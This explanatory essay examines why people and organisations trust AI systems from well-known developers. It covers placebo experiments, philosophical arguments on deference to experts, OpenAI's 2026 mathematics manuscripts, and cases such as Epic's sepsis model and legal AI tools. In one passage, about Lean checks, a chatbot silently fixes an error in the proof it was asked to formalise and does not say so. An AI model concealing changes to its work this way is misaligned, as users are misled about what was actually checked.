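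### Spending as a sign of confidence

Customers can learn something from an expensive advertising campaign even if the advertisements contain no information. Suppose a campaign costs $10 million and persuades a million people to try a product that earns $4 on each sale. The first sales bring in only $4 million. If the product is good and each customer buys it three more times, the total rises to $16 million, and the company is $6 million ahead. If it is bad and nobody comes back, the company loses $6 million. The campaign therefore makes sense mainly for a company that expects its customers to return.

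In 1989 the marketing researchers Amna Kirmani and Peter Wright ran a series of experiments on how people react to the apparent cost of an advertising campaign. They argued that people take a large expense as a sign of effort, and effort as a sign that the company's managers believe in the product. People who thought a campaign was more expensive sometimes expected a better product, but the effect weakened when they had another explanation for the spending, such as desperation.

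If this applies to AI, the reason for the spending should matter as well as the amount. People should be less impressed by a developer's billions if they learn it is spending them to catch up with a rival. That wouldn't follow from a halo effect or from a shortcut based on expertise. An unknown company with a huge budget should also gain as much credibility as a famous one with the same budget.

The idea that people treat spending as a sign of a developer's confidence is harder to test with AI, because AI developers spend a lot of their money on computing power rather than advertising. A user who thinks a costly model must be better may believe that more computing power makes better models, regardless of how confident the developer is. A researcher could separate the two explanations by telling some people about spending that can't improve the answers, such as a television campaign, and others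 about spending on training the model. If the television campaign also makes people accept more answers, they are probably treating money as a sign of confidence.

The argument also assumes that customers notice when a product is bad. That assumption is reasonable for soap, but the weaker participants in *From Helping Hand to Stumbling Block* couldn't tell ChatGPT's invented mathematics from correct answers. Customers like them might come back to a bad product, so the company could recover its advertising costs without making a good one.

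### Copying the people whom others copy

In a 2001 theoretical paper based on existing research, the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed an evolutionary explanation of prestige. People save a lot of trial and error by copying others, and gain most by copying the most skilled. But skill is hard to judge, especially for a beginner. A good hunter may have a bad week, and a beginner may not know what good technique looks like. In their account, the beginner instead notices whom other people watch, listen to and treat with respect, and copies that person. Henrich and Gil-White distinguish this freely given deference from dominance, in which people defer out of fear.

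Because the beginner can't tell which of the hunter's habits make him successful, she may copy many of them, including some that have nothing to do with hunting. Prestige can therefore carry over from one field to another. People who admire a company for its phones might be more willing to accept its chatbot's medical advice.

Unlike the others, this explanation predicts that acceptance depends on who else relies on the system, even if nothing about the developer changes. Chevrier found that relying on ChatGPT was correlated with thinking that others trust it, which fits this prediction. But that finding concerns popularity, or how many people use a system, rather than prestige, which depends on whether respected people use it. To compare the two, a researcher could tell one group that most students choose an unnamed system, tell a second group that most mathematics professors choose the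 same system, and tell a third group nothing about its users.

It's less clear that a tendency to copy people extends to companies, since a beginner can't watch a developer at work the way she can watch a hunter. People may also imitate others for reasons other than trust. A manager may buy the market leader's product mainly to avoid blame if something goes wrong, whether or not she believes its answers.

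### When people only think an AI is helping

A sugar pill can make patients feel better because they expect it to. Researchers have looked for a similar placebo effect with AI by telling people that an intelligent system is supporting them when there isn't one. These experiments measure what people expect of the system and how well they then perform, but the supposed AI gives no answers for them to accept or reject.

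In the second experiment of *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022), 75 people unscrambled letters to make words. They solved 40 puzzles without support and another 40 while an AI supposedly watched them through a webcam and adjusted the difficulty to their stress. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023), people identified letters that flashed up for a twentieth of a second while a sham AI supposedly set the pace. Von Felten and colleagues had 28 people click on targets with an ordinary office mouse, which the researchers sometimes described as AI-assisted.

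| Task and measure | Without AI | With sham AI |
|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles: expected number correct, out of 40 | 21.1 | 24.4 |
| Word puzzles: actual number correct, out of 40 | 24.3 | 24.5 |
| Letters: people's own estimate of number correct, out of 200 | 130 | 142 |
| Letters: actual share correct | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Mouse: expected performance, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Mouse: combined speed and accuracy, in bits per second | 5.54 | 5.57 |

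(The estimates for the letters combine what people said before and after the task.)

In all three experiments, people expected to do better with the AI, but their performance hardly changed. Only Kloft and colleagues found a difference they could distinguish from zero. Their participants were less than one percentage point more accurate and 7 milliseconds faster with the sham AI. Participants sped up more with practice, by 23 milliseconds from the first half of the experiment to the second. Von Felten and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed one this small.

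The expectations are easier to reproduce, but the questions may have encouraged them. Von Felten and colleagues told participants that they were about to test an AI-assisted mouse and then asked how they would do compared with the other versions, so polite participants could tell which answer the researchers hoped for. Politeness doesn't fully explain the belief, though. Although the mouse and its settings were the same throughout, people interviewed afterwards described the version with the supposed predictive AI as smoother and faster, and one was pleased that it needed smaller hand movements.

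Kosch and colleagues also found that the people who expected the most from the AI improved the most with it. This could mean that high expectations do help people who really hold them. But people gave their second estimate after finishing the first set of puzzles, when they already had some idea of how they were doing, so the estimates may partly have been good predictions.

A negative description of an AI seems to do little to lower these hopes. Kloft and colleagues told half their participants that the AI was unreliable and had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed, but these participants still expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up with 90 people, everyone read the negative description, but only some had to pass a quiz on it before continuing. Those who had to pass the quiz expected less of the AI. They no longer expected to get more answers right with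 it, though they still expected to be faster. Part of the optimism therefore came from people who hadn't taken in the warning.

Outside AI, *Beyond expectations* (2026) reports a different pattern in older adults who took an online test of perception and attention. Those who expected a benefit felt they had improved but did no better than a control group. A negative suggestion did affect performance.

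The experiments also provide little evidence that more impressive technology raises expectations further. In the first experiment by Kosch and colleagues, with 255 people, a simple system that supposedly made puzzles easier after mistakes raised expectations. A more sophisticated one that supposedly read faces and heart rates had no significant effect. Von Felten and colleagues added a fake biosensor to their mouse in one condition, and people expected no more of that version than of the one with software alone. Yet students in the interview experiment by Chu and colleagues responded to the more advanced description. One possible reason is that the weaker system was labelled "Basic", which may have lowered expectations. The sham AIs in the other experiments had no such label.

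Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, a press release about the letter experiment, suggests that marketing exploits the placebo effect, which may exaggerate or hide small differences between versions of a language model. Both claims may be true, but the experiment compared a sham AI with no AI, not different versions or developers.

Messages about AI can also affect whether people accept its answers. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In their second study, 604 participants, some of whom had watched no video, looked up facts with the help of a model's answers. Those who had seen the "machines" video, which explained how a model generates text, were less likely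 to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. Readers can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject, but they have to read the answer. The video may have worked by making people read more closely, which would fit the idea that people often accept answers to save effort. The videos didn't compare developers, so it remains unknown whether a famous name would make people read less closely.

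## How much should a developer's reputation count as evidence?

It may be reasonable to accept an answer because a famous company built the system, though people may also do so to save effort or because they admire the company. Nobody has time to check everything, and a good developer's systems are probably right more often. Philosophers disagree about whether these reasons justify deferring completely.

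### The case for deferring

A patient can't work out by reasoning alone whether two drugs are safe together. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that training gives experts a significant advantage, so a novice who tries to settle a dispute between experts herself is unlikely to succeed.

A person's own judgement may even make things worse. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, imagines someone who knows she is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. She will do worse if she weighs the colleague's word against her own impressions than if she simply accepts the colleague's word, partly because the same blind spots will affect her weighing.

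The legal philosopher Joseph Raz turned this into a general argument, which Lackey quotes at length. If a source makes fewer mistakes than a user does, and the user has no other relevant information, following the source lowers her error rate to the source's, while overruling it leaves her with her own higher rate. For example, suppose that on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the user alone would be right 70% of the time and an AI system 95% of the time, with unrelated errors. They will disagree on 320 questions, and the system will be right on 285 of those. If she always follows the system, she gets 950 questions right. If she sticks to her own answer in half of the disagreements, she gets only 825.

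The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that once we have identified an expert, we should follow that person's advice every time. She cites experiments in which people and rats predict whether a light will flash green or red. If it flashes green 75% of the time, people tend to predict green 75% of the time, so they are right about 62.5% of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time.

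A large company also has a lot to lose from errors. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi asks why an expert's judgement should count as evidence at all, and quotes Goodwin's description of an appeal to expert authority as a "blackmail and bond transaction". The bond is the expert's reputation, which she stands to lose if her claim is wrong, so listeners have some reason to trust her. A developer with millions of customers has more to lose in this way than an unknown one.

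An error damages a company's reputation only if somebody notices it and blames the company. A chatbot may answer millions of questions a day, and one wrong answer about a drug rarely becomes a scandal. The company therefore has a strong reason to avoid frequent or embarrassing errors, but a weaker one to make sure any particular answer is right.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

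On Zagzebski's view, an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces her other reasons. She still has those reasons but no longer weighs them. Zagzebski compares this to a driver who accepts the law's authority and stops at a red light without weighing the law against being in a hurry. A person may defer this way if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working out the answer herself.

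Lackey objects that Zagzebski's view would make it rational to believe almost anything. Someone raised among white supremacists could conscientiously judge that her group is the best guide to the truth, because the group taught her how to judge. Lackey's other example is a churchgoer who regards his pastor as an authority on morals. If the pastor tells him that women are morally inferior to men, the view requires him to set aside all the evidence that they aren't.

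A defender could reply that an outrageous statement is a reason to stop treating the pastor as an authority. That seems right, but the churchgoer can recognise the statement as outrageous only by using the reasons he was supposed to set aside. Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers, much as Lange wants users to treat an AI's output as one reason among others.

Much of this disagreement depends on a condition in Raz's argument, that the user has no other relevant information. A user with only a vague hunch about a legal question nearly meets this condition, and she should probably ignore her hunch. But if the system cites a court case that she can't find in any database, she has relevant information about that particular answer, even without a law degree.

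### What a warning sign adds

Suppose system A is right 95% of the time on some task and system B is right 85% of the time. A warning sign, such as an untraceable citation, appears in 40% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, whichever system wrote them. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 answers from each system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 150 |
| Wrong answers with the sign | 20 | 60 |
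| Right answers | 950 | 850 |
| Right answers with the sign | 19 | 17 |
| Chance that an answer with the sign is wrong | 20 of 39, or 51% | 60 of 77, or 78% |
| Chance that an answer without the sign is wrong | 30 of 961, or 3% | 90 of 923, or 10% |

A's better record still counts when the sign appears, because A's answer then has a 51% chance of being wrong, compared with 78% for B's. But an answer from A with the sign is about five times as likely to be wrong as an answer from B without it. The sign multiplies the odds of an error by 20 (40% divided by 2%), whereas choosing B over A multiplies them by only about 3.4. Users who ignore an untraceable citation because a better company built the system are therefore ignoring the stronger evidence.

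The sign is a reason to check an answer, not to throw it away. Someone who rejected all 39 of A's suspicious answers would avoid 20 errors but lose 19 correct answers. Someone who looked into them could find 20 of A's 50 errors by checking only about 4% of its answers. If she picked 39 answers at random instead, she would expect to find about two errors. (The other 30 errors have no sign, so a clean-looking answer isn't a guarantee.)

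### How a novice can judge a developer

This calculation assumes that the user knows how accurate the two systems are, and she can't learn that from a company's name. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between rival experts when she can't judge their claims directly. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (such as credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He also defines a "reputational expert" as someone widely believed to be an expert, whether or not he is one. A reputation therefore may or may not reflect any of these kinds of evidence.

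Some of this evidence is weaker for AI systems. Goldman says that an expert who answers objections quickly and smoothly may know the subject better, but he warns that a skilled debater can give the same impression. A chatbot answers nearly every objection quickly and smoothly, even when it is wrong. To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A developer's tests of its own model call for similar caution because the developer has an interest in the results.

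Agreement can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Goldman imagines a guru with a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes. Once we know what the guru thinks, we learn nothing more from his followers' agreement, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong. A second person's agreement is extra evidence only if she is more likely to agree when the first person is right than when he is wrong. Millions of people who use a chatbot because it is famous may be in the same position as these followers.

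In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers seem to add some evidence if they are careful about whom they follow. If ten hospitals each tested several systems and chose the same one, their agreement would be strong evidence in its favor, even if their doctors now accept most of its outputs.

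Goldman thinks that a track record may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can often assess one without being experts, because many claims become easy to check later. For example, hardly anyone in 2000 could work out whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a user who can't judge a chatbot's code by reading it can test it by running it.

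### Why spending is weaker evidence than a record

A short record on the right task can be surprisingly informative. A system that is right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of getting 20 questions in a row right (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36), while one that is right 85% of the time has only about a 4% chance. So if a user thinks a system is equally likely to have either accuracy, and then finds no errors in 20 of its answers, she should now be about 90% confident that it is right 95% of the time.

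The developer's spending would be equally good evidence only if large budgets were about nine times as common among systems like A as among systems like B. That is unlikely, because most well-known AI companies spend enormous sums. Suppose, using invented figures, that very rich developers make 90% of the more accurate systems for some task and 60% of the less accurate ones. Learning that the developer is very rich would then raise the user's confidence from 50% to only 60%.

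A developer's spending is only indirect evidence that an answer is good. The money has to go into the model rather than advertising, the user has to be talking to that model, and the improvement has to extend to her kind of question. A test on her own task doesn't depend on these conditions, so once she has a good result, knowing the budget adds little.

A developer's size and expertise are still some evidence when a model is new and has no track record. A track record also has weaknesses. It goes out of date when the developer changes the model, it can mislead if the developer chose which answers to show, and results on 20 easy questions are weak evidence of performance on hard ones. Goldman mentions Robyn Dawes's critique of mental health professionals, who have impressive credentials but whose real expertise Dawes strongly doubts. The remedy is for someone to measure results on the task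 in question.

### Long answers

Even a good measured record describes accuracy on single claims, while chatbots often write long reports with many claims. If a report has 20 independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 36%. For a system like B, the chance is 4%. A system would need to be right on 99.7% of claims to have a 95% chance of getting the whole report right.

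The claims in a report are rarely independent. If a chatbot misreads a company's accounts, it may get every later figure wrong too, and if it reads them correctly, the later figures are probably right. Errors that cluster like this make both perfect reports and very bad ones more likely. On average, one claim in 20 is still false.

This is why "their system is 95% accurate" can be true and still be a poor reason to forward a report unread. Mathematical proofs are a severe case because one bad step can invalidate everything after it. If a proof has 1,000 steps and each is 99.9% likely to be right, the proof has only a 37% chance of containing no error, again assuming that the steps are independent.

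### When a check is worth its cost

Checking everything would make most AI systems useless. A simple rule is to check an answer when

chance of error × chance that the check finds it × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose an accountant asks system A for a client's filing deadline. A mistake would cost $5,000 in penalties, and she would almost certainly catch it by spending ten minutes, worth $20 of her time, on the tax authority's website. An office worker asks the same system for a summary of an industry before an informal meeting. A mistake would waste about $200 of people's time, and an hour of checking would cost $60.

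| | Chance of error | Chance the check finds it | Loss | Expected saving | Cost of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing deadline | 3% | 95% | $5,000 | $142.50 | $20 |
| Industry summary | 3% | 80% | $200 | $4.80 | $60 |
| Industry summary with an untraceable citation | 51% | 80% | $200 | $81.60 | $60 |

The accountant should check, and the office worker shouldn't bother unless she notices a warning sign.

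People seldom know the chance of error this precisely, but they can calculate how high it must be for a check to be worthwhile. For the accountant, it must be above 0.42% ($20 divided by 95% of $5,000). A good reputation can't plausibly show that a chatbot is that reliable, so she should check the output regardless of who built the chatbot. For the office worker, the threshold is 37.5%, so she can accept a clean-looking summary from either A or B.

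In both cases the decision is the same for either developer. The developer matters only when the break-even point falls between the two systems' error rates. For example, if checking the summary cost the office worker $10, the break-even point would be 6.25%, and she should check a clean-looking summary from B but not one from A.

The type of check also matters under this rule. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure takes only a few seconds, but it may repeat its mistake, and a check that never finds errors isn't worth any time.

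### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems, most of it made by an unreleased model. Very few people can judge such work. In February, OpenAI had written in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. Most readers therefore had to rely on what they knew about the company to decide how much to believe.

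OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, which is the kind of clustering described above. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that the company credited an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Finding the problems itself would be better for OpenAI's reputation, though auditing the work before publication would be better still.

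Some of the manuscripts came with much stronger evidence than a company's reputation. OpenAI had translated many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors, so in Goodwin's terms it put up a smaller bond for them.

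The unchecked 58% of the main results are probably less reliable than the checked ones, because a false result shouldn't pass a Lean check. If 5% of all the main results were false, all of the false ones would be among the unchecked results, and the error rate there would be 5 divided by 58, or nearly 9%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results that lack a Lean check.

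The release also shows only part of the model's track record. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, so the 372 published families of results correspond to about 9% of them. That could still be a remarkable achievement, but readers deciding how far to trust the model's next proof would need to know how often it produced a convincing but false proof for the other 91%. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

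A Lean check has limits too. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, and it corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid proof. The check succeeded even though the written argument was still wrong.

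Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In one place, the paper claims a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean version needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. They don't claim the paper's proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A reader can therefore have good reason to believe the theorem and still need to check the paper before using one of its steps.

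Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. OpenAI's earlier *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems. The company said there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

The coverage also drew on other people's reputations. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the manuscripts, and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the results as "confirmed" by that group. The group said that its participation did not validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. Someone who read only the Engadget article would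 have wrongly believed that the mathematicians had endorsed the results.

OpenAI asked people to rely on its word even more heavily on 26 October, when it announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe particles, exists in the mathematical sense. Hindustan Times reports that the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said it would like to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Given the company's earlier successes, outsiders can reasonably consider the theorem more likely to be true, but they can't examine the proof or look for warning signs in it.

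OpenAI's name may have been most useful in getting people to read the October manuscripts. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A record of real results is a good reason to open such a file, even when the first page looks like nonsense, but the mathematician still has to check whether the proof works.

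## Why do organisations trust a large vendor, and what has followed?

Unlike most people who use a chatbot alone, a hospital or a city government can test a product on its own records for a few months before anyone relies on it. Many organisations still buy AI systems largely on the vendor's word. Like individuals, they may want to save effort, but they also have reasons that arise only when several people share a decision and one of them may later have to defend it.

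### A choice that is easy to defend

An old business saying is that no one ever got fired for buying IBM. According to IP Glossary's *No one ever got fired for buying IBM [computers]*, IBM never seems to have used the phrase in its advertising, though one of its slogans was "At IBM, we sell a good night's sleep." The saying describes a manager who buys what her peers buy because it's hard to criticise her for it. The blog Farnam Street gives the example of someone booking a flight for the boss, who will blame the airline if the plane is late leaving Heathrow, the usual airport, but will blame the person who booked it if it is late leaving London City.

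Fear of being fired can lead a manager to buy the worse product. Suppose a famous vendor's system has a 10% chance of failing and an unknown vendor's has a 5% chance. The manager thinks she would be fired after one in ten failures of the famous system, but after half the failures of the unknown one. Her risk of being fired is 1% with the famous system and 2.5% with the unknown one, so she picks the famous one, even though it is twice as likely to fail.

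There is little research on how often this happens. Kim and Ahn (2019), in *Defensive Behaviors of IT Purchasing-Related Stakeholders*, wrote that nobody had yet studied defensiveness in IT purchasing. They describe people involved who try to avoid personal risk or minimise later changes instead of pursuing the organisation's goals. But that doesn't show that such people favour large vendors or skip testing. A nervous manager might test a product very thoroughly to have a report to point to later.

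### When everyone assumes that somebody else has checked

If 100 hospitals use a product and each has a 5% chance of testing it carefully, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one has done so. A new buyer could reasonably assume that someone would have noticed a serious fault. But the chance is lower if each hospital tests less because it expects the others to, and a careful test doesn't help other buyers if they never hear about the result.

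Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) analysed survey answers from 2,562 American hospitals in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. Among hospitals that used machine learning, the share that said they had evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024. Between 70% and 80% had models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. The share that weren't sure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8%, even though the person answering was typically the hospital's chief information officer.

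In 2024, about three in ten of these hospitals didn't report evaluating most of their models. Some may have assumed that the vendor or other hospitals had evaluated them, but others may have lacked the staff.

Employees may make the same assumption about their managers. A nurse who sees a warning in the hospital's official records system could easily assume that someone senior has tested it. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research on AI tools that organisations offer to customers and staff, and argue that promoting a tool as reliable or already vetted invites people to treat its answers as checked. But they acknowledge that researchers haven't yet established whether people scrutinise these tools less than other sources, such as an ordinary web search.

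### Secrecy about the product

Even organisations that want to test a product may not get the information they need. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven American cities. Five of the seven cities couldn't develop AI themselves. Employees described vendors who withheld performance data, calling it proprietary, and said they had little leverage to demand it. Cities also acquired some cheap or free tools without the usual review, which applied only to purchases above a certain price.

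Some governments have tried to solve this by asking every vendor the same questions. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, has a FactSheet of 23 open-ended questions about how a product works and how its developer evaluated it. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues read 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed vendors and officials. Vendors often saw the FactSheet as marketing or as a low-risk obligation, and their answers often lacked the detail that officials needed. The coalition lists completed FactSheets in a public registry, but its reviewers mainly check the answers for completeness, not accuracy. An official who finds a product in the registry might therefore wrongly think that somebody has vetted it.

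Smaller vendors can be secretive too. Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine vendor representatives, all from organisations with 200 people or fewer. A large vendor may find it easier to refuse to disclose information, because a city that already depends on its software can't credibly threaten to switch vendors.

Four well-known cases give some idea of what happens when organisations rely on a vendor. In each, it helps to separate what buyers knew about the vendor from what they knew about the product, and to ask who could have tested the product.

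### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that can damage organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hospitals knew Epic well, and 56% of American hospitals and health systems used its software, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

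Hospitals knew less about the sepsis model itself. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021) notes that Epic reported these figures jointly with a customer, University of Colorado Health. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, but nobody had validated it independently, according to a Wired finding repeated in Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

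Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations but caught only 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. In signal detection terms, those counts give a d′ of about 0.5. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time, and these were the patients an alert could have helped most.

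Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic and the Michigan team had defined sepsis differently. Epic hadn't miscalculated, but it had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and left out scores that came after a doctor had acted. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later test in which the model did no better than a coin toss when it used only data from before patients received any tests or treatment. It had apparently been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

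A hospital had the model's scores and its own patients' diagnoses, so it could have discovered much of this without Epic's help. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports Epic's reply that customers could see the formula, its inputs and its accuracy measurements. But Wong's team complained that hospitals had to rely on confidential documents that no journal had reviewed, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). This secrecy made it hard for hospitals to learn from one another.

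These figures no longer apply to hospitals that have upgraded. Epic released a second version in 2022 that each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems.

| | First version, tested in Michigan | Second version, tested at four health systems |
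|---|---|---|
| AUC that Epic reported | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| AUC that outside researchers measured | 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of sepsis cases caught | 33% | 60% |
| Chance that a patient with an alert has sepsis | 12% | 13% to 26% |

The columns aren't a fair comparison, because the researchers used different definitions of sepsis and set the second version's alert level to catch 60% of cases. But when they ran both versions on the same patients, the second did better at every site, and the first had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84.

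This time, a hospital that trusted Epic's figures would have been roughly right about the AUC, but it still wouldn't have known where to set its alerts. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold score of 14 at one site and 37 at another. The model also can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and this affected 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version as of August 2025, and more than 100 still used the old one.

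It's hard to tell how much Epic's reputation had to do with any of this. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that hospitals using Epic's records were about 20 percentage points more likely to use AI than those using another vendor's. Hospitals using Epic may trust it more, but it is also easier to switch on a model that already works with the hospital's data.

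### IBM Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then worked with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a famous New York cancer hospital, on Watson for Oncology, which suggested treatments for individual patients. Buyers therefore knew that two impressive organisations were behind it. But winning a quiz isn't evidence that a system chooses good cancer treatments, and the hospital's expertise might not carry over to the software.

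In 2017, the journalists Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz reported in the health publication STAT that IBM had not run clinical trials of the product or let outside scientists review it critically. Hospitals could at least compare its suggestions with their own doctors' choices. Somashekhar and colleagues did this in 2018 for 638 breast cancer patients at a hospital in Bengaluru, and found the two agreed in 93% of cases. This agreement doesn't show that patients did better, or who was right in the other 7%.

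In 2018 Ross and Swetlitz described internal IBM documents that listed unsafe and incorrect recommendations by the system. According to the documents, this was partly because the system had been trained on a small number of invented patients. The documents also recorded a Florida doctor's complaint to IBM that his hospital had bought the product for marketing and couldn't use it for most cases. If he was right, IBM's name helped to sell the product because the hospital wanted to impress patients, and its doctors judged the product for themselves instead of deferring to the name.

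IBM no longer sells Watson for Oncology, and in 2022 it sold much of its health data business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

### Legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters

Nearly every American lawyer knows LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, the legal databases that have long dominated the market. When both companies added AI tools that answer legal questions, they advertised them as a solution to the problem of AI inventing cases. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said its system reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". The companies said the tools were more reliable because they retrieve real legal documents before writing an answer based on them.

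In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 legal questions to AI tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of them accurately, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. A second Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers more than 60% of the time.

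The companies' claims depended partly on what they meant by a hallucination. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It linked to a real case that a different judge had decided. The link worked, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in a narrow sense. The researchers point out that, by that standard, a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question and never hallucinate.

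Lawyers with a subscription could test the tools, but outsiders had more difficulty. Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access three times and granted it only after they had published their first results. Even a lawyer with access would need time to find these errors. She can see in seconds whether a case exists, but she has to read it to find out whether it supports the answer.

The results describe the tools as they were in the spring of 2024. LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards and said that it was promising hallucination-free links, "not perfection". The test questions were deliberately varied, and some contained false assumptions, so the error rate on a lawyer's routine questions could have been lower. Magesh and colleagues tested only the tools, so we don't know how many lawyers believed the advertisements or stopped reading the cases.

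### Horizon at the UK Post Office

Horizon is accounting software that the UK Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Its maker was ICL, a well-established British computer company owned by Fujitsu of Japan. Although Horizon is not an AI system, the case is relevant because courts and managers accepted its figures over the word of people who said the figures were wrong.

Subpostmasters, who ran branches as their own businesses, had to make up any shortfall that Horizon showed. Helpline staff told many of those who called that nobody else was having problems. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases involving Horizon's figures.

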